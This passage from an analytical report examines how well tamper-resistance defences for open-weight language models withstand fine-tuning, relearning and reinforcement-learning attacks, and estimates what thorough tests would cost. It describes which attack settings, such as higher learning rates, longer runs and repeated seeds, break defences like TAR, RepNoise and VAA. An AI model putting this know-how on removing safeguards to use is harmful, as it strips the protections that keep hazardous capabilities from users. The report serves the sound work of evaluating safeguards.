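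About 75 percent of the questions in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data used to train the defence and run the attack. When Qi and colleagues used separate sets, the defended and undefended models were about equally harmful after the attack. RepNoise was also sensitive to its settings. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced it, reports that more passes of defensive training produced a model that was easy to attack.

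Qi and colleagues have a plausible explanation of why some attacks on TAR had failed. The gradients were enormous in the first few steps, and the researchers suspect that the resulting sudden change to the weights ruined the model before it could relearn anything. Training that stayed stable at the start avoided this. If they are right, TAR mostly interfered with a certain style of training and left the knowledge in the model. The result with harmless data also suggests this, because the model recovered knowledge that the new training data didn't contain, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

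The defense also made the model worse in other ways. TAR's designers released a second version after finding that the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities mistakenly included biology texts. Changing the question format no longer exposed the knowledge the defense was meant to suppress, but the new version answered "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. It scored 4.8 percent on a test of school mathematics, against 74.4 percent for the original Llama. It also complied with more harmful requests in general, fulfilling 18.8 percent of them on one test, compared with 4.3 percent for the original.

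Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug in a data-loading tool, which had overridden their random seeds. As a result, their test attacks had presented examples only in orders already used in the model's defensive training. After fixing the bug, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps. They maintain that TAR holds up consistently for 500 steps in nearly all their attacks.

The revised biosecurity tests use 26 attacks, mostly of 500 steps, with three seeds each. TAR's average score after an attack is 35.2 percent, compared with 61 to 66 percent for the other methods tested. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues refer to "hundreds of steps". This is a much smaller and more believable claim than 5,000 steps, although the scores behind it are still averages, not worst cases.

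### How many steps is a moving target

Even the figure of "hundreds of steps" depends on the attacker's settings. Domenic Rosati, who led the design of RepNoise, has since worked on measuring resistance by the number of steps an attack needs. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), he, Zeng and colleagues ran relearning attacks on defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B at several learning rates. The table below gives the average number of steps for four of the defences, with the final score on hazardous biology in brackets. ELM and RMU are unlearning methods.

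| Defence | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 (61%) | 33 (64%) | 23 (62%) | 20 (67%) |
| RMU | 510 (56%) | 40 (63%) | 30 (63%) | 23 (65%) |
| RepNoise | 510 (47%) | 40 (63%) | 30 (63%) | 33 (65%) |
| TAR | 510 (31%) | 126 (61%) | 66 (64%) | 66 (62%) |

The repeated 510 appears to be the step at which the runs stopped. A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would report that TAR had survived more than 500 steps with its score barely changed from the initial 29 percent. At five times that rate, TAR failed after 126 steps. TAR held out longer than the other three, so the look-ahead training helped somewhat. But 66 steps is hard to reconcile with a claim of hundreds of steps, even allowing for the different Llama model and attack.

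### Letting the attack run

Qi and colleagues showed that small changes to an attack can overturn a result. Zloczower and colleagues instead ran a plain attack for a long time. They applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B). They attacked each defended model with LoRA at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended originals in the same way for comparison.

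Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. They saved and tested 21 checkpoints per run. They used a version of StrongREJECT to score the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, and measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. The smallest rise was only 0.022, but the average was 0.372 and the largest was 0.520. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made little difference. After three passes, the undefended model finished at 0.528 and the six defended ones finished between 0.515 and 0.527, so even the best defence lowered the final result by only 0.013.

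Most of the defences also did little to delay the attack. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, although Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay an attack. Some models became more capable during the attack. With Vaccine on Llama 2 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 while the general ability score rose from 45 to 54 percent.

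The clear exception is VAA on Zephyr, which never went above 0.069 at any learning rate. VAA finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily under attack and gives them extra weight. But it also lowered Zephyr's general ability score from 66.4 percent to 42.5 before any attack, a loss of more than a third. After the attack at the highest learning rate, the score was 37.8.

In other runs the attacker got harmful answers, but the model lost ability. With VAA on Qwen3 at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while ability fell from 45.5 percent to 25.5 percent, about what guessing would give. An attacker would have little use for that final model, though an earlier checkpoint might be better. CTRAP did less well on Zephyr. It is supposed to make a model collapse when attacked, but harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 and ability dropped only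 from 57.4 percent to 50.1 percent.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to how local the protection is. The robust-basin defences protect a small region around the released weights, and Booster and CTRAP simulate one step ahead. An attacker is free to take 3,375 steps and reach weights that the defender never trained for.

The study used only one dataset, one attack objective and one seed per run. Using a single seed is a concern given what Qi and colleagues found, although bad luck with seeds can hardly explain 72 out of 72. The study also didn't test TAR, RepNoise or any other safeguard that follows the information-removal template. Its attacks ran for at most 3,375 steps, so nobody knows whether VAA on Zephyr would survive 10,000.

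However, the attack used in the 72 runs was very simple and did not need to be tailored to the defences. In one version of the paper, Zloczower and colleagues also describe attacks designed with the defences in mind, and report that these broke every defence they tried.

### How large a budget should a test assume?

Passing a test shows that a safeguard withstood attacks within a particular budget. TAR can therefore hold for 500 steps on average and fail at 1,000 steps in the best of five runs without contradiction. Qi and colleagues compare this to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that it can't be opened. Calling a model "tamper-resistant" without stating a budget leaves out how much of an attack it can withstand.

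The attacker's budget also has several parts, including the number of steps and the number of tries. Zloczower and colleagues gave the attacker more steps, Qi and colleagues mostly gave it more tries, and each change was enough to break a defence. A test that allows many steps but runs each attack only once can still miss failures that repeated tries would reveal.

How much compute and access a test should allow depends on who might weaken the safeguard. At the low end is a customer who weakens a model's refusals by accident. Rosati and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from motivated attack, and it needs a much smaller test. A few fine-tuning runs like the ones customers ordinarily do would cover most of it.

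For deliberate attacks, Tamirisa and colleagues set a sensible upper limit by assuming that nobody will use a significant fraction of the model's pretraining compute, because an attacker with that much could train a new model without safeguards. This limit is far above what anyone has tested. Qi and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, the largest attack in the RepNoise tests, took about 9 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. Pretraining the same model took about 10²³, so the attack used roughly a millionth as much compute. An attack a thousand times larger would still use only about 0.1% of the pretraining compute.

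Most attackers would give up long before spending $100,000 to break a model's safeguard, because they have alternatives, such as downloading a similar model with no safeguard for free. The budget worth testing is therefore the cost of getting the same help another way. That cost is highest for the most capable open-weight models, which have no equally good substitute, and for any model that contains dangerous knowledge the others lack.

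Designers of defences can fairly reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Some people will give up if their first attempt fails, so a defence that can be broken may still stop them. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and present it as a supplement that increases the resources attackers initially need. Qi and colleagues agree that the defences they broke may still make some attacks harder, and that protection against accidental damage would be real progress.

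The comparison with safes and locks makes safeguards on open-weight models look stronger than they are. A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because an alarm may bring the police in ten. No one will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so the attempt can go on for months. A burglar also has to crack every safe separately, whereas Tse and colleagues warn that one team's altered model can serve everybody. If the attack costs $10,000 and a thousand people download the altered model, that works out to $10 each. Raising the price does more against a thief who steals a closed model's weights and keeps them secret, since that thief pays the whole bill, but anyone able to steal the weights can probably afford it.

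There is also a question of how far a defender can raise the price. Rosati and colleagues approach this through the mathematics of training. For a well-behaved loss and the best training method of the standard kind, they give the number of steps k that guarantees a result within ε of the lowest possible loss as

$$k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}-1$$

where θ₀ is the starting weights, θ_* is the weights the attacker wants to reach, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. Fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal, so the defender can't do much about the distance between the two. That leaves L. When the loss curves sharply, big steps overshoot, and the attacker has to take many small ones. Raising L a hundredfold makes the attack about ten times longer.

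SpecDef, a defence designed by Rosati and colleagues, slows training by stretting some of the model's weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the stretch, so that the model's answers stay the same. It takes less than 15 seconds to apply to a model with 20 billion parameters. But Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about this kind of defence can restore fast training, and that doing so increases the model's size only linearly. SpecDef could therefore slow down people who don't know it's there or don't understand it, but it would do little against an expert.

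*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* finds that defences built to resist fine-tuning can fail against tampering that takes fewer resources.

The practical answer for an overseer is to stop treating the test as pass or fail. Like Dahlgren and Muhamed, Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring throughout the attack, and they would also attack an undefended model in the same way for comparison. A result might then read, "The undefended model gave way after 50 steps and the defended one after 2,000, in the worst of 40 trials." A regulator could weigh the number of steps needed to break the safeguard against the harm that the broken model could do.

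It is reasonable to start with the budget at which the developer claims the safeguard holds, but the overseer should also test beyond it, because the developer probably chose a budget at which the defence works. If the model without its safeguards would be only mildly dangerous, testing modestly beyond that budget is enough. If it could give serious help with a pathogen, the overseer should keep raising the budget until either the safeguard fails or the money runs out, and should report which happened.

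## How much compute the tests take

The cost of the tests depends on the size of the model, the length of each attack and the number of attacks. A thorough set of sweeps on a model with about 7 billion parameters costs between $9,000 and $36,000 in chip rental. Sweeps on a much larger model cost roughly a few hundred thousand dollars, which a government institute can probably afford. The harder problems at that size are getting enough linked chips to hold the model and finding people who know how to train it.

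### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. A common rule of thumb for the total in a training run is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model trains on.

The chip uses two of the six operations to predict the next token, roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight. It uses the other four to work backwards from the error. With about two per weight, it calculates how the error depends on the activations in each layer, so that it can pass the error back to the layer before. It uses about two more to calculate how the error depends on the weights, so that it can change them.

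LoRA avoids most of the calculation for changing the original weights, so it takes about 4PD of compute, a third less than full fine-tuning.

Real runs use more compute than the rule predicts. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32PD when they pretrained their models. They attribute most of the excess to activation checkpointing, which saves memory by discarding activations and recalculating them when needed. This repeats the prediction step, which adds about two operations per weight and brings the total to about 8.

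### A model with 7 billion parameters

The models in that study have 6.86 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. With the measured factor, pretraining one of them took

$$8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The longest attacks on these models used about 300 million tokens. By the same formula, each takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.055 percent of pretraining compute. A tester who ran 40 trials of each of nine attack types at this length would do 360 runs and use about 6.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 20 percent of pretraining compute.

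The 360 attacks use 108 billion tokens in total, about 20 percent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The compute ratio depends only on tokens, because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations and cancels out. The share is this high mostly because these models were pretrained on so little text. For a model pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, the same tests would take about half a percent of the pretraining compute.

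Pretraining took about 15,632 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 558 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one attack should take 8.5 GPU-hours. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or 34 GPU-hours, but it isn't clear whether that covers one run or all four. If it covers all four, each took 8.5 GPU-hours, as estimated. If it covers only one, fine-tuning ran at about a quarter of the speed of pretraining, which wouldn't be surprising for a small job on two chips. The 360 runs would therefore take about 3,100 GPU-hours in the first case or about 12,200 in the second.

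EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports an implied H100 rental price of $2.95 an hour at the end of November. At that price, the tests would cost about $9,000 or $36,000, depending on which reading is right. Pretraining the model again would cost about $46,000.

Tests of refusals usually take much less compute because the attacks are shorter. The longest trials that Hossain and colleagues allowed had 1,024 steps of 16 examples, with at most 2,048 tokens per example, for a total of under 34 million tokens. On a model with 8 billion parameters, such a trial takes at most about two GPU-hours, even at a modest 300 trillion operations a second. All 320 fine-tuning trials on one model would take no more than 640 GPU-hours and cost less than $2,000. The actual total must be well below that because most trials were shorter. Their embedding attack takes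 seven to eight times as much compute per run as fine-tuning, so 40 trials of it would nearly double the total.

### A model with 100 billion active parameters

Now take an invented large model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The same attack, run 360 times, needs

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times (3 \times 10^{8}) \times 360 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If each chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 30 percent of an H100's theoretical maximum, the tests take about 60,000 chip-hours and cost $177,000 at $2.95 an hour. Prices vary considerably between sellers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the average transaction price was $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the tests would cost $164,000 to $212,000.

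The speed of the chips is a bigger uncertainty than the price. If fine-tuning the large model ran at a quarter of the speed that O'Brien and colleagues got in pretraining, the tests would take about 129,000 chip-hours and cost about $380,000.

The tests take little compute compared with training the model. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), relays a clarification that this figure includes training after pretraining. Since the figure covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more.

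The 360 attacks would use about 1,500 times less compute than a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. This comparison slightly understates the tests' relative compute use, because a model with 100 billion active parameters would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to use 10²⁶ FLOP. If it trained on 20 trillion, pretraining would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 185 times as much as the tests. The ratio in dollars is similar. Willison (2025) relays Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $30 million, the $177,000 for the tests would be about 0.6 percent of that.

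For some tests, compute may not be the largest expense. To test whether a model can learn dangerous biology, the tester needs good texts to train it on and good questions to test it with afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. An overseer can reuse a dataset for the next model.

### Fitting the model into memory

A tester with too few chips can do the same computation by running them for longer, but extra time doesn't help if the model doesn't fit in the chips' memory. In that case, the tester can keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory and move it in and out, but this slows training badly.

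Developers usually store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters fills about 2 terabytes (TB). LoRA needs that much plus a little for the added matrices. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the standard optimizer (the program that decides how far to move each weight), needs about 16 bytes per weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that very small changes don't vanish in rounding
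- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients

That makes 16 TB for a trillion parameters. The table gives the smallest number of chips that could hold each amount.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips for LoRA (2 TB) | Chips for full fine-tuning (16 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 25 | 200 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 15 | 114 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 12 | 89 |

In practice a tester needs more than this, because the chips also have to hold activations and most servers come with eight chips. On H100s, a realistic setup might be 32 chips for LoRA and 256 for full fine-tuning, at about $94 and $755 an hour. The 60,000 chip-hours of testing would take 78 days on 32 chips and 10 days on 256. The quoted price is for a single chip, so a tester who wants 256 of them on one fast network for ten days may have to pay more or rent them for longer.

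The 7-billion-parameter model is no trouble by comparison. Full fine-tuning takes about 110 GB, which fits on two H100s.

Testers can fit a large model on fewer chips, but the methods for doing so may weaken the attack. One method is to use an optimizer that stores fewer numbers per weight than AdamW. When Hossain and colleagues included two such optimizers, SGD and AdaFactor, in their automated search, the best attacks still used AdamW. This is weak evidence because they tried it only with LoRA on one model, but a tester who switches optimizers to save memory should check that the attack still works as well. With LoRA, the tester can also round the frozen weights to four bits each. This shrinks them from 2 TB to 0.5 TB, which fits on a single server of eight H100s. But rounding changes the model slightly, so a failed attack on the rounded version doesn't prove that the original would have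 resisted.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open-weight models, need the most memory relative to the arithmetic they perform. Some of their layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has about 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion of them for each token.

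The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, but the chips have to hold all the parameters because the next token may need different experts. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, therefore needs the 60,000 chip-hours calculated above and the memory shown in the table.

Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to train. The experts sit on different chips, so at every mixture-of-experts layer in every training step, the software has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the other chips have to wait for that expert's chip to finish. A small attack dataset, with a thousand or so examples, may also leave some experts with hardly any training. The tester also has to decide whether to train the router, and whether to add LoRA matrices to every expert or only to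 the parts of the model that all tokens share.

Common fine-tuning libraries handle ordinary models well, but a new mixture-of-experts model may need custom code before it trains properly on several servers. An overseer would want engineers who have done this before. Hossain and colleagues didn't attack any mixture-of-experts models, so their study doesn't show how well fine-tuning attacks work on them.

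Bugs in the training code are a particular danger because they can make a model look safe. If a bug stops the weights from changing properly, the model keeps refusing, and the tester may credit the safeguard. Qi and colleagues got stronger attacks on TAR, using a model with 8 billion parameters, just by switching to a widely used training library. A sensible precaution is to run the same code on a version of the model without the defence, if there is one. Otherwise, the tester can try to teach the model something new and harmless. If it can't learn that either, the code is probably at fault, although some defences also slow down harmless training.

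Full fine-tuning can also require a lot of storage. Each saved copy of a trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB, so saving 21 checkpoints in a run would take 42 TB. With LoRA, the tester only has to save the added matrices.

### Scoring and repeated runs

The 6PD rule covers training, but testers also have to question each attacked model and grade its answers. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 72 runs on defended models and 24 on undefended ones. The 96 runs took 324,000 training steps and produced 2,016 checkpoints, which together gave about 2 million written answers and 1.2 million multiple-choice answers.

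If every training example and every written answer had reached the limit of 512 tokens, the models would have trained on about 1.3 billion tokens and written about 1 billion. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per weight, compared with 4 for training on one with LoRA, so writing the answers would have needed about 40 percent as much arithmetic as the training. Writing probably took a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic, because a model writes one token after another and the chip must read the weights from memory for each one, which leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused.

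Published tests rarely report actual timings to check this against. Zloczower and colleagues did not report total GPU-hours because their records left out some of the time spent writing answers, judging them and building the defences.

Scoring's share of the compute depends on the length of the attack. The share is very small when each run trains on 300 million tokens and is tested once, at the end. If each of the 360 attacked models answered 900 questions at 500 tokens per answer, they would write about 160 million tokens in total, roughly half of what a single attack trains on. But after an attack of 64 steps, answering the questions may well take longer than the training did. Models that reason at length before answering can easily write ten times as much, which raises the compute needed for scoring accordingly.

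A tester can save money by grading answers with a small model that runs on its own machine, but the scores may not match those from a commercial model. Hossain and colleagues graded answers with such a model and with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The two graders mostly ranked the models in the same order of harmfulness, but their scores differed. The undefended Llama 3 8B averaged 0.85 across the malicious attacks with GPT-4o-mini and 0.76 with the small grader. A regulator that sets a limit on the score would therefore have to specify the grader.

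Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the random seed. Running all 360 attack configurations on the large model with five seeds each would take 300,000 chip-hours and cost $885,000. It's much cheaper to repeat only the best settings for each of the nine attacks five more times, which adds 45 runs and about $22,000. But this plan can miss settings that work only some of the time. If settings work in only 30 percent of runs, there is a 70 percent chance that they failed in the original sweep and won't be chosen for repeat runs.

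### Cheaper sweeps

Since trying different settings takes most of the compute, a tester can save compute with a small pilot, trying many settings on short attacks with little data and then running only the best ones in full. But a safeguard can withstand the pilot attacks and still fail against the full one. Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and 2 percent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence cut harmfulness after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences they tuned.

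Using too little data has a similar, milder effect. When the same team increased the number of harmful examples in a LoRA attack from 64 to 3,000, the best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.7. So a pilot can rule out learning rates that break the model or barely change it, but it's poor evidence that a safeguard works.

The tester could also drop some attack types. One form of jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives, was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models in the comparison. Running it alone would cut compute by eight-ninths but miss the most harmful attack on the other seven models. The loss might be small, since its average score of 0.84 was close to the 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA. But these attacks all target refusals, and they could rank quite differently against another kind of safeguard.

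Early stopping saves compute by ending attack runs that seem unlikely to succeed. It works well when the model has collapsed into nonsense, but when the model still refuses, it makes defences that work by delay look stronger than they are. In the relearning attacks by Rosati and colleagues, one learning rate broke TAR after 126 steps on average, so a rule that ended every run still failing at step 100 would probably have missed those successes.

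A safer way to save compute is to do one long run and test it at many points, instead of doing a separate run for each length. For the 21 checkpoints that Zloczower and colleagues used, separate runs would take about three times as many steps. But they warn that the learning rate was still rising at the early checkpoints, because the run's schedule raised it over 3,375 steps. An attacker who planned a short run would raise the rate sooner and might succeed in fewer steps than these checkpoints suggest.

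A simple check from earlier research on attacks against machine-learning models is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack does any better. Doing this for the best run of each of the nine attacks on the large model would cost about $9,000, or 5 percent of the sweep. This seems well worth it, because a clear improvement would mean the original budget was too small.

The largest saving may come from finding good settings on a small model and using them on a large one from the same family. Suppose the tester ran all 360 attacks on a model with 8 billion parameters, then ran only ten trials of each attack on the large model, starting from the settings that worked best. The tests would take about 20,000 chip-hours instead of 60,000 and cost about $58,000.

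The settings are much less certain to carry over. The best learning rate often changes with model size, and a mixture-of-experts model may behave differently from a small ordinary one. Hossain and colleagues ran new sweeps on their two larger models rather than trying to transfer settings. Under the competing-objectives attack, harmfulness reached 0.88 on Qwen3-32B and 0.89 on Qwen3-8B. These results suggest that the same kinds of attack work at both sizes, but not that the same settings do. The small model may also have had different safety training, in which case the tester would be tuning the attack against the wrong safeguard.

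## Tests that need reinforcement learning or pretraining from scratch

Most of the attacks described so far only remove a model's refusals. The resulting model gives a lower bound on the danger, because anyone who can train away refusals can usually also train the model to be better at the harmful task. A model that gives mediocre help with virology right after its refusals are removed might give good help after training on a few thousand virology problems.

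Measuring how capable a model could become after a fine-tuning attack takes reinforcement learning, which needs more software and more chips than the short runs in the last section. Testing whether a data filter works can be even more expensive, because a fair comparison requires pretraining a model from scratch.

### Training a model to do more harm

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This requires a way to recognize good answers, but no written examples for the model to imitate. RL therefore suits long tasks where success is easy to check, such as breaking into a practice computer.

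In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used RL to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before the company released its weights. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but without the ability to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At $2.95 an hour, a million dollars buys about 339,000 H100-hours, more than five times what all 360 attacks on the hypothetical large model would take. The paper doesn't report OpenAI's actual spending or, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, the number of examples or training steps.

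The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts until refusals fell to nearly zero. Its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions, held up. They also trained two specialist versions. They trained the biology version, which could browse the web, on public, in-house and machine-written questions. The cybersecurity version worked in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program to find a hidden piece of text.

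OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, its own closed model, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It had already judged o3 to be below "High", a threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If gpt-oss at its worst was weaker than o3, it should therefore be below the threshold too. Releasing it would also add little to what was already available if existing open-weight models had similar ability. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3, which lacks the training that makes the model refuse requests.

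| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
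| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Set by 12 biologists with PhDs | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts on the long written answers, where the released version scores zero because it refuses. It did worse than them at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that skill. On four other tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

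The cybersecurity training achieved very little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues convincingly explain that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and neither helps much in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks, and browsing turned up something useful only 4 percent of the time.

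For gpt-oss, removing refusals and adding a browser was nearly a sufficient test, but this may not hold for other models. OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through a great deal of RL before the experiment, and a model with less prior RL might have improved much more. The scores also date from August 2025, and newer models start from a much higher level.

The researchers maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival open-weight models, so the study overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was on them. This bias makes OpenAI's own model look more dangerous, which is the right direction for a safety test to err. In other ways the test may have been too weak, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and nobody tried putting back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

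### What an outsider would need to repeat it

OpenAI ran this test itself, on a model it wanted to release. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model hadn't reached High. OpenAI also asked outsiders to review the method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

METR (2025) describes what that involved. METR received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, which OpenAI's guidelines limited to changes feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, although METR's table adds up to eight. Some of the adopted changes clearly improved the test. For instance, after METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI reran all the models on a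 corrected version because the earlier one had overstated their performance.

METR also asked what would count as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them, so outsiders can't check how the scores led to the verdict. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved its account before publication. That account mentions no training or testing by METR itself. This kind of review can catch a poor choice of benchmark, but it would probably miss a bug in the training code or an attack that stopped too soon.

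Anyone can now download gpt-oss-120b and try the experiment. Full fine-tuning would take about 1.9 TB of memory, or at least 24 H100s. RL also needs chips to generate the model's attempts at a task, which can be very long when the model uses a browser or terminal. Each attempt needs an isolated environment and a reliable scoring method.

The training data may be harder to get than any of this. OpenAI used in-house biology datasets, one created with a specialist firm, and published only an outline of the method. An outsider could therefore run a comparable test but not the same one, and no outsider appears to have published a comparable test.

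Software is becoming less of an obstacle. *Bait* (2026) presents a defence against harmful RL on models that act as agents. Its release includes code for running such an attack through Tinker, a commercial model-training service, and scripts for experiments on open-weight models. A small team can therefore run an RL attack without a big lab's software, though that doesn't mean it can match OpenAI's attack. A weak RL attack, like a badly tuned sweep, can make a safeguard look stronger than it is.

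### Models that never learned the material

RL mostly builds on what a model already knows. A developer that filtered its pretraining data may claim that this leaves RL little to build on. Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), AISI and the University of Oxford.

The team compiled a list of 6,178 specialist biology terms and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, or 8 to 9 percent of all documents. Their weak filter did the same for most of pretraining, but in the final stage a small language model checked the flagged documents and only those it judged harmful were removed. The team then pretrained models with the same design on filtered and unfiltered text.

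| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25 percent on all three tests. When the tester hides the options and checks which one the model gives the highest probability, the filtered models score at or barely above the guessing rate. Their multiple-choice scores are higher, probably in part because of test-taking tricks. On the original set of biology questions, always picking the longest option scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

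The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of hazardous biology. The team stopped pretraining around when it passed 50 percent on the original questions, and filtering lowered the score by only 8 to 12 points.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on papers closely related to the test questions, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted it better than models with defences added after pretraining in all but one comparison. The paper plots the scores during the attack but doesn't list them, so it's hard to say exactly how much ignorance remained at the end. The curves also average two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs at a single learning rate, so they may hide the attacker's best run, as TAR's average did. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't affect the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that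 scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the size of their attack with that of attacks in ten earlier papers. Four of those papers used at most 20 training steps. The longest run, by Łucki and colleagues, took 3,000 steps but used only one example per step.

| Tester | Most steps | Most examples per step | Steps × examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
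| Deeb and Roger | 1,570 | 4 | 6,280 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 500 | 128 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 1,000 | 64 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |

The new attack ran for ten times as many steps as the one by Qi and colleagues but processed only two and a half times as many examples. The real gap may be wider, since the comparison uses each paper's longest run and largest batch, which may not come from the same run.

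A University of Oxford press release (2025) quoted Casper, one of the study's leaders, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself is more cautious and says that 10,000 steps isn't very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimated that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable text. They interpret the reported 17 hours on two chips as the total for all four attacks, which supports the lower of the two estimates in the previous section. This interpretation is probably right, because AISI staff worked on both studies.

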